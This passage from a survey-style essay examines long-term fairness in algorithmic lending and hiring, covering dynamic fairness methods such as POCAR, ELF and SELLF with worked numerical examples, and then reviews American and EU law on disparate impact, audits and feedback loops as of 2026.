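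A lender can learn a policy subject to a fairness constraint. In *Fairness with Dynamics*, Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019) give applicants their own reward, 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. They define demographic parity over time as requiring the discounted average of this reward to be the same in both groups. Because the constraint covers an average, the lender could favour one group in the early years and make up for it later.

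### When the lender knows how people respond

In Wen and colleagues' loan example, the state is a pair of numbers that work like counts of past repayments and defaults. If an applicant's numbers are 8 and 2, the bank puts the chance of repayment at 8/10, or 80%. Another repayment raises it to 9/11, or 82%, and a default lowers it to 8/11, or 73%. A refusal can count as a fraction of a default, because the applicant may turn to more expensive loans. If a refusal counts as half a default, the chance falls from 80% to 8/10.5, or 76%.

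A bank that knows the transition probabilities can find the best fair policy exactly with a linear program, provided that there are finitely many states and nobody changes group. For each state s and action a, the program chooses λ(s, a), the discounted share of all decisions that will consist of taking action a in state s. People can only be in a state if they started there or moved there, so the shares must satisfy

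Σₐ λ(s′, a) = (1 − γ)D(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ λ(s, a)P(s′ | s, a),

where D(s′) is the share of people who start in state s′ and P(s′ | s, a) is the transition probability. Total profit and each group's loan rate are both weighted sums of these shares. Standard software can therefore maximize profit while keeping the loan rates equal.

The best fair policy may have to make some decisions at random. If everyone in group A has the same score and the bank lends to 80% of group B, it can match that rate only by choosing 80% of group A at random. Without a fairness constraint, a policy with no randomness can always do as well as any other.

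*Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* approaches the problem from the other end. It looks for one policy that the lender never has to change and that brings the population to a fair state from any starting point. Under a fixed policy, each group's scores form a Markov chain, which moves people between scores with fixed probabilities. Let μ list the share of the group at each score, and let P_π be the table of transition probabilities under policy π. The shares stop changing when

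μ = μP_π.

The equilibrium qualification rate in Zhang, Tu and colleagues' model is a version of this equation with two states, qualified and unqualified.

A group reaches the same μ from every starting point if its chain is irreducible and aperiodic. Irreducible means that a person with any score can eventually reach every other score. A strict cut-off can violate this condition if refusals leave scores unchanged, because people below the cut-off never move and the final distribution depends on how many people started there. Aperiodic means that the chain has no regular cycles. If everyone at 620 moved to 660 each year and everyone at 660 moved to 620, the shares at the two scores would swap forever. With n possible scores, both conditions hold if a person who starts at any score has some chance of being at each score exactly n rounds later.

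The lender then chooses the policy that earns the most once the population has settled, subject to these conditions and a limit on unfairness. In a test with the 2003 credit scores and assumed transition probabilities, the groups' true positive rates could differ by at most 1 percentage point. The policy met this limit in the long run and earned only slightly less than one that maximized immediate profit. A lender that retrained every round to satisfy equal opportunity reached a similar gap by lending to everyone.

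In another test, based on the COMPAS reoffending data, the decision maker had to estimate the probabilities. The target was again a gap of 1 point.

| Source of the probabilities | Final gap (points) | Average gap over 200 rounds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Old records | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Learned from scratch during use | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| Old records, then updates during use | 1.0 | 2.5 |

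With old records alone, the final gap was seven times the target, although the decision maker's final utility was within 1% of the best possible. In Creager and colleagues' tests, too, errors that hardly affected profit greatly changed the outcomes for groups.

Updating the policy solved the problem in this simulation, where the results of each decision are available immediately. A real lender may wait years to learn the effect of a loan, and some loans last 30 years. With each update, two people with identical files may also get different decisions because they applied at different times.

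The convergence conditions also determine which kinds of outside help can have lasting effects. A one-time subsidy that raises people's scores can make the path to equilibrium fairer, but the population still reaches the same equilibrium. A lasting change requires different transition probabilities. In one simulation, advising refused applicants on how to qualify raised the share of good borrowers who got loans from about 81% to 94%. This method rules out multiple equilibria, but Hu and Chen's labor market had more than one, so their temporary hiring rule could have a permanent effect.

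### Training in a simulator

If there are too many states for these calculations, a lender with a good simulator can use reinforcement learning. The obvious way to include fairness is to subtract a penalty from the reward. *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems* warns that the learner may exploit a badly chosen penalty, for instance by collecting small, safe rewards without ever achieving the overall goal.

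Its method, POCAR, leaves the reward unchanged and applies the penalty to the "advantage" used in proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Lear and Zhang also used. An action's advantage is how much better it did than the policy's average in that state, and PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. If the gap between the groups exceeds a tolerance, POCAR subtracts an amount proportional to the excess from the advantage, and a further amount if the latest decision widened the gap. With a tolerance of 5 points, a gap of 12 triggers a penalty on the excess of 7. If the gap then grows to 14, POCAR penalizes both the new excess of 9 and the increase of 2.

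The penalty on the excess is the same whether the lender lends or refuses, so on average the penalty on increases should have more influence on what the policy learns. Someone still has to choose the weights on both penalties, which is a value judgment about how to trade profit against fairness. In simulations of incident monitoring, lending and vaccination, POCAR achieved higher utility and smaller fairness violations than earlier strategies.

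### Learning on a real population

Without a simulator or reliable estimates, the lender has to learn from the effects of its own decisions. In *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, Yin, Raab and colleagues define the state as the whole population's distribution of features and outcomes, and the action as the choice of a classifier. The lender works in K episodes of H rounds each and revises its policy between episodes.

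Write V_r for the expected total reward over an episode and V_g for the expected total fairness score, where higher is fairer. Let c be the required fairness score, sₖ the population at the start of episode k, πₖ the policy used then, and π* the best policy that meets the requirement. Two quantities measure how badly the lender does while it learns:

Regret(K) = Σₖ [V_r(π*, sₖ) − V_r(πₖ, sₖ)]

Distortion(K) = max{0, Σₖ [c − V_g(πₖ, sₖ)]}.

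Regret is the reward lost by not knowing the best policy from the start, and distortion is the total shortfall in fairness. Yin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm L-UCBFair keeps both below a bound that grows roughly in proportion to H²√(d³K), where d is the number of features that describe the population and the classifier. If the number of episodes, K, quadruples, the bound doubles, so the bound on the average per episode halves.

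This protects the people affected less than it may seem to. Distortion is a net total, so an unusually fair episode can cancel out an unfair one. The benchmark also restarts each episode from the population's current state. If the lender's early mistakes ruin many borrowers, later regret measures its policy only against the best possible policy for the ruined population.

The proof also requires that at least one policy meet the fairness requirement by some margin, and that rewards and transitions be linear functions of the d features. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that real populations often violate such assumptions. They also tried a deep reinforcement learning method that doesn't need them, but it has no guarantee.

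### Testing a policy before using it

A lender may prefer to keep its current policy until it has evidence that a new one is safe. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* presents an algorithm, ELF, that looks for this evidence in records collected under one earlier classifier. Each record includes the person's features, the earlier classifier's prediction and a later measure of well-being, such as savings rate two years after the decision. Unlike repayment, well-being can be measured for people who were refused loans, although the lender would have to keep track of them.

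ELF trains a candidate classifier on one part of the records and tests it on the rest. The test is a form of off-policy evaluation. It multiplies each person's measured impact by

(new classifier's probability of the prediction they received) / (old classifier's probability of it).

If the old classifier predicted repayment for 10% of similar people and the new one would predict it for 50%, each person who received that prediction counts five times. As with other reweighting methods, the old classifier must have had some chance of making every prediction the new one might make.

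ELF then works out how low the true average impact could plausibly be. Suppose the lender requires that group A's average score not fall, and accepts a 10% risk of error. In the test records, the reweighted score changes average +12 points with a standard deviation of 100. If the test covers 100 people, the lower confidence limit is 12 − 1.29 × 100/√100, or −0.9, so ELF returns "No Solution Found". With 400 people, the limit is 12 − 1.28 × 100/√400, or +5.6, so ELF returns the classifier.

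The probability that ELF returns a harmful classifier is then at most 10% across all runs, including those in which it returns nothing. If it returned a classifier in only a fifth of runs, up to half of those classifiers could be harmful and the guarantee would still hold.

The experiments used records of young people leaving foster care in the United States to predict who would find full-time work. A new classifier was required to ensure that Black and white youth each did at least as well, on average, as under the old one. In the main experiment, every classifier ELF returned met this requirement, while methods designed for static fairness criteria always failed for Black youth. With 4,096 records, ELF found a solution 91% of the time. With 1,000 records, its accuracy was 83%, compared with over 90% for the other methods.

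The delayed impacts in these experiments came from an invented formula. The static methods had no access to those impacts, so their failure isn't surprising. The requirement is also modest, because it prevents a new classifier from making either group worse off than before but allows an existing gap to continue or grow.

### When outcomes for refused applicants are missing

Many long-term methods assume that the lender eventually learns who would have repaid, including the people it refused. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* studies the case where the lender never learns this about the people it refused. Predicting the missing outcomes can hide a gap between two groups, even if the predictor is equally wrong about both.

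In the worked example, 62% of group A and 86% of group B would repay, and the profit-maximizing bank refuses 80% of A and 20% of B. Suppose the bank overestimates the repayment rate of refused applicants by 10 points in each group. It then overestimates the overall rate by 8 points in A (0.8 × 10) and by 2 points in B (0.2 × 10). It sees rates of 70% and 88%, so a gap of 24 points looks like one of 18. In general,

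observed gap = true gap + (r_B e_B − r_A e_A),

where r is the share of a group that the lender refuses and e is its average prediction error for those people.

The true gap stays below 5 points if the observed gap and the term in brackets are both below 2.5. The lender can't directly measure its errors for refused applicants, but it can estimate an upper limit on those errors from the people accepted under all its earlier policies, giving more weight to those who resemble the people it now refuses. This works badly if the two groups are very different. The paper's algorithm, SELLF, therefore adds a penalty to PPO when a policy separates them too sharply, which encourages the lender to accept some riskier applicants.

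In a simulated lending environment, each method began with a capital of 1,000.

| Method | Gap in true positive rates (points) | Gain in capital |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, profit only | 38 | 625 |
| POCAR, using accepted applicants' outcomes | 37 | 627 |
| POCAR, using everyone's outcomes | 5 | 157 |
| SELLF | 3 | 246 |
| SELLF, always refusing the least promising applicants | 5 | 326 |

Without outcomes for refused applicants, POCAR was almost identical to pure profit maximization, because the true positive rate among accepted people is always 100% and there was no measured gap to correct. SELLF nearly removed the gap but reduced profit by about 60%. In a simulation of school admissions based on a Brazilian exam, where the goal was equal pass rates, no method got the gap below the target of 5 points. The gap was 12 points under SELLF and 15 under PPO.

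In *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) count missing outcomes as one of six kinds of uncertainty. A lender may not know which inequalities it should correct, whether its data represent the population, whether its features measure the right things or whether its model is sound. It is also uncertain about each prediction and about what would have happened to the people it refused.

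Predictions tend to be less certain for groups that lenders have historically excluded, because there are fewer records of their members. Lee and colleagues suggest accepting an applicant if the upper end of the prediction's confidence interval clears the cut-off. If the cut-off is 80%, an applicant at 75% plus or minus 3 points is refused, while one at 75% plus or minus 10 gets a loan. In their simulations of ten quarters of lending, however, the methods that explored uncertain cases performed much like a lender that didn't explore.

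The method that did best under biased data also counted the gains and losses from refusals. But the utility formula treats refusing a good borrower as just as large a loss as accepting a bad one. A bank that followed it would lend to anyone more likely than not to repay, even if defaults were so costly that the bank needed an 80% chance of repayment to break even. The paper gives a different formula for training, so it is hard to tell how much of the good results a real lender would see.

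### Is it acceptable to decide by lot?

Exploration means trying uncertain decisions to see what happens. Lee and colleagues warn that random decisions can treat similar applicants differently, which may be unlawful in some settings and may seem unfair even where it is legal. The benefits can also take a long time to appear. Lee and colleagues cite simulations by Kilbertus and colleagues in which policies with random decisions didn't overtake fixed ones until round 50.

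Approving applicants at random is easier to defend than refusing them at random. A lender that approves someone it would normally refuse learns whether that person repays, while randomly refusing a good applicant denies them a loan and reveals nothing about whether they would have repaid. Kilbertus and colleagues' "semi-logistic" policies therefore approve every applicant who seems profitable and randomize only among the others. The South African lottery also randomized only among refused applicants.

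A loan granted at random to gather data can still hurt a borrower who defaults. If lenders make more of these loans where they are most uncertain about repayment, members of poorly documented groups will receive more of them and probably suffer more of the defaults. Since the lender keeps the information, it seems fair that the lender should bear more of the cost, for instance by charging less interest or forgiving part of the debt after a default.

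### When the policy changes who applies

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the transition probabilities are the same under every policy. Palit and colleagues use a performative Markov decision process, in which the transition probabilities and rewards change with the policy, because people's willingness to apply depends on how the lender has treated their group. In their simulator, Eutopia, a group applies more often as its average wealth rises. Each approval also adds 0.3 to the group's application rate, an effect that fades to 0.04 after one unit of time.

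Palit and colleagues argue that, to use an ordinary process, the state would have to include the policy itself. Adding the application rate instead might seem simpler, but they object that the lender can't observe this rate directly. If a group stops applying, it also stops generating data, so two policies could look the same in the lender's records while having different effects on the group's wealth.

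This argument is convincing about what a lender can learn, but less convincing as a mathematical claim. In Eutopia, application rates depend only on wealth and past approvals, so a state that included everyone's wealth and a running total of recent approvals would contain all the necessary information. A real lender doesn't know the wealth of people who have stopped applying, so its problem is missing data.

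Eutopia compares an ordinary learner, which ignores how its policy affects applications, with one that accounts for this effect. Under most of the goals tested, the ordinary learner eventually approved almost everyone and earned about 1.1 million. With a goal of equal opportunity, the learner that accounted for the effect earned 7.4 million and soon narrowed the gap in approval rates to 1 percentage point, after which the constraint no longer affected its decisions. But men were wealthier at the start and applied more often, so they eventually received four times as many loans per person as women. The share of women who got a loan in each episode peaked at 5% to 7% and then fell to 1.8%.

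Equal opportunity compares only the people who apply, so the lender kept satisfying it while women disappeared from the applicant pool. When the goal was to reduce the wealth gap, nearly everyone in both groups got a loan at some point. That result depends partly on the generous assumption that defaults in Eutopia don't reduce a borrower's wealth.

Training took 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds each. If each round lasted a month, training would take more than 16,000 years, so a lender could train a policy this way only in a simulator. Palit and colleagues add that in live experiments on long-term harm, researchers would have to deliberately use policies they expect to hurt a protected group.

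### What each method needs

All the guarantees below assume that people keep responding to decisions in the same way. This assumption is hardest to defend for effects that take years to appear, because a recession or a new competitor may change how people respond before a lender has measured the effects.

| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues' linear program | Finitely many states, known transition probabilities | The most profitable policy that meets the constraint, if one exists | None beyond the known probabilities |
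| Fixed policy with a fair equilibrium | Accurate transition probabilities, convergence conditions | Reaches the fair state from any start | Records of people over time |
| POCAR | A realistic simulator, outcomes for everyone | None | Many simulated decisions |
| Yin and colleagues' L-UCBFair | Linear dynamics, fully observed population | Average regret and unfairness shrink over time | Repeated use on real people |
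| ELF | Old classifier gave every relevant prediction some chance | Limited probability of returning a harmful classifier | Delayed impacts under one old classifier |
| SELLF | Every kind of refused applicant had some chance of acceptance earlier | Conditions that keep the true gap small with high probability, though training may not meet them | Outcomes for accepted applicants, some exploration |
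| Palit and colleagues' performative learner | A realistic model of who applies | None shown for fairness | Very long simulations |

A lender could combine some of these methods by estimating a fixed policy from old records, using ELF's test to check that the policy is unlikely to harm either group, and then updating it as new outcomes arrive. Each update would need the same test, and the lender would still have to look outside its own files for people who had stopped applying.

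## Do laws and audits check effects over time?

The best-known American tests for biased selection compare groups of applicants from a single period. European law has a few duties that extend beyond a single period, but most don't apply yet, and they mainly concern a system's data and performance.

### Tests on one year's applicants

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. An employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the result is below 0.8, the agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact, and the employer may have to show that its procedure is valid for the job. Demographic parity would require a ratio of 1, so the rule is a looser version of that criterion.

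New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires the same calculation for software that screens candidates for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must have calculated these "impact ratios" within the year before the employer uses the tool. If the tool produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

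Suppose an employer fills seasonal jobs every year, and 1,000 people from each of two groups apply in the first year. It hires 50% of group A and 40% of group B, so the ratio of the two rates is 0.8, which just passes. Everyone it hires applies again the next year. Of the people it rejects, 80% in A and 50% in B apply again. To keep the example simple, nobody new applies and the selection rates never change.

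| Year | Applicants (A, B) | Hired (A, B) | Impact ratio | B's hires divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000, 1,000 | 500, 400 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 900, 700 | 450, 280 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 810, 490 | 405, 196 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 656, 240 | 328, 96 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

The employer passes every year because the test counts only that year's applicants. The groups started at the same size, so the last column shows what the ratio would be if the test still counted everyone who applied in the first year. Equal selection rates wouldn't keep the groups the same size, as with the lender that refused men and women equally often.

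The ratio can improve because people leave. Suppose the employer rehires the same 500 people from A and the same 400 from B every year. By the fourth year, so many rejected applicants have stopped applying that the employer hires 66% of A's applicants and 84% of B's. The ratio is then 0.79, which indicates adverse impact against A under the four-fifths rule.

The agencies foresaw part of this problem. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if the employer's actions have disproportionately discouraged one group from applying, but there is no formula for measuring this. In New York, employers must publish the number of applicants in each category, so anyone who kept the old audits could see the number of applicants from B fall. The law doesn't require anyone to compare audits, and an auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of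 the data.

Even these snapshot tests may not last. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The dispute is about disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms one group without good reason. The opinion would limit it to practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former agency leaders replied that Supreme Court decisions have found no such conflict.

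The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on disparate impact, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. The doctrine would remain law, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. A separate proposal (EEOC, 2026) would end the EEO-1 report, in which larger employers count their staff by race, sex and type of job. Local Law 144 takes its categories from that report, so New York might have to define its own.

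### European duties that look ahead

Article 15(4) of the EU's 2024 AI Act explicitly addresses feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. High-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness or select job candidates. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and must address any feedback loops that remain.

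Article 15(4) would clearly cover a lender's model that retrains every night on repayments from the people it approved, because its refusals determine which data it gets. Pagan and colleagues classify this as an ML model loop. If a lender instead keeps the same model and cut-offs for ten years, the system never learns from new data and the provision doesn't apply, even if the loans ruin many borrowers. A borrower who loses a home after a default, or an applicant who never returns, matters under the provision only through their effect on the system's later data.

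Article 72 applies to all high-risk systems, whether or not they keep learning. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Those requirements don't require that borrowers end up better off or that a group keep applying, so a provider could comply for years without measuring delayed impact.

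Article 27 deals more directly with the effects on people. Before a lender first uses a credit-scoring system, it must describe which groups the system is likely to affect and how the system might harm them. The lender must update this assessment if it thinks the facts have changed, but it doesn't have to track people over time to check.

As of December 2026, these duties have almost no practical force. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed Articles 15 and 27 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for credit and employment systems, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 72 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the postponed part of the Act contains both the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements that providers must monitor compliance with. The European Commission's guidance on monitoring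 plans is due by 2 September 2027.

Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a system is on the market before its postponed date, the Act's rules for high-risk systems will apply only if its design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore install a credit model in November 2027 and use it for years without having to follow those rules. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If retraining doesn't count as a significant change in design, Article 15(4) could fail to cover many of the systems it was written for.

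### Effects tests in American lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other traits in any aspect of a loan. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the act, recognised an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed that test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that ECOA's text lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other discrimination laws. The old test rested on congressional reports from 1975 and 1976, one of which said that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as the lender's motives.

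The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact, and since 2024 courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. The new rule may therefore not be final. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to challenge it (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). This was the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

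For now, protection against disparate impact depends on the type of loan and the state. Disparate-impact claims remain available for mortgages, because the Supreme Court accepted them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts that the rule will most affect credit cards, car finance, personal loans and some small-business credit. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict rules of their own, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. If the lender in the running example makes unsecured personal loans, neither the CFPB nor the FTC will now check whether a neutral cut-off disproportionately excludes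 group B.

The same rule narrowed a ban on discouraging applicants, which is the part of American credit law closest to the problem of people who stop applying. The old version covered any oral or written statement that would discourage a reasonable person from applying because of race or another protected trait. The CFPB now limits the ban to statements that show an intent to discriminate. Even the old version probably wouldn't have covered a long record of ordinary refusals, because it was about statements.

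### Which remedies are legal?

Many of the policies in earlier sections give each group its own cut-off. If the groups are racial, a lender that accepts a member of B with a score of 620 and refuses a member of A with the same score is treating them differently because of race. ECOA prohibits this directly, and the end of the effects test didn't change that. Title VII, which covers hiring, is even more explicit and has banned different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests since 1991.

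A lender can still change a rule that applies to everyone. In the table of twenty applicants, lowering the common cut-off from 640 to 600 approves one more applicant from each group, both of whom would repay. The gap in true positive rates falls from 33 percentage points to 17. A common cut-off can't usually close such a gap completely, but the lender could also look for a model that predicts repayment about as well as the current one and refuses fewer applicants in group B who would repay.

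ECOA has an exception for special purpose credit programs, which serve people who otherwise probably wouldn't get credit or would get it on worse terms. Until July 2026, a for-profit lender with a suitable written plan could limit such a program to one racial group. The new rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to limit these programs. *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (Volkova, 2026) reports that seven federal agencies also withdrew 2022 guidance in August that had encouraged the programs.

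European law gives companies more freedom to look for bias. Article 4a, which the European Union added in 2026, lets them process sensitive data such as ethnic origin when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. For lenders and other companies that use high-risk systems, it specifically mentions cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", but doesn't require them to look for bias. A company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, and can't pass the data to anyone else. These privacy rules are sensible, but they would make it hard to learn how refused applicants of each ethnic group were doing five years later, perhaps as customers of another bank.

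Permission to use the data doesn't make separate cut-offs legal. EU directives from 2000 and 2004 prohibit companies from treating customers less favourably because of ethnic origin or sex. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers use statistics to set different premiums for men and women. Both directives allow member states to adopt measures that compensate for disadvantage, so a national scheme might permit separate cut-offs. But a bank that introduced them on its own would be taking a serious legal risk. The directives also prohibit neutral rules that put one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rules are an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

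### Should a lender answer for later outcomes?

In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026), a former chair of the EEOC defends checks based on effects because hiring software can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. This argument is at least as strong for slow effects. In the seasonal-job example, group B can disappear without anyone intending it, and no single decision reveals it.

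But a borrower's score two years after a loan also depends on wages, illness, rent and other lenders. If a factory closes in a town where many members of group B live, their scores will fall whatever the bank did. The Office of Legal Counsel takes a similar position on hiring. Plaintiffs would have to show that the practice itself, and not outside factors or other practices, caused a disparity (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*).

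A bad economy can lower a group's average credit score, which is a good reason not to penalise a lender for the fall alone, but a weaker reason not to measure the effect of its loans. Suppose group B's average falls by 12 points in a bad year. Borrowers just above the cut-off lose 15 points, and refused applicants just below it lose 10. Both sets of people faced the same economy, so the loans probably explain about 5 points of the borrowers' loss. A regulator could ask for this comparison instead of the overall change. It wouldn't work for a small lender with few applicants near the cut-off, and it wouldn't show much about borrowers with much higher scores.

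Legal liability for outcomes could also backfire. A lender that had to keep a group's average score from falling could refuse loans to the group's riskier members. The Office of Legal Counsel objects that liability for effects already pressures employers to make decisions based on race. Liu and colleagues' results give this worry some support, since a lender under pressure to equalise selection rates may make loans that hurt the people who get them. I think this is a reason to check what happens to borrowers rather than ignore effects altogether.

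Counting departures requires fewer assumptions. An employer could report how many people it rejected in each group and how many of them applied again. In the seasonal-job example, the return rates of 80% and 50% would be visible in the second year, while the impact ratio was still 0.8. The employer could then ask people why they hadn't come back, since the difference alone wouldn't prove that it had treated anyone unfairly.
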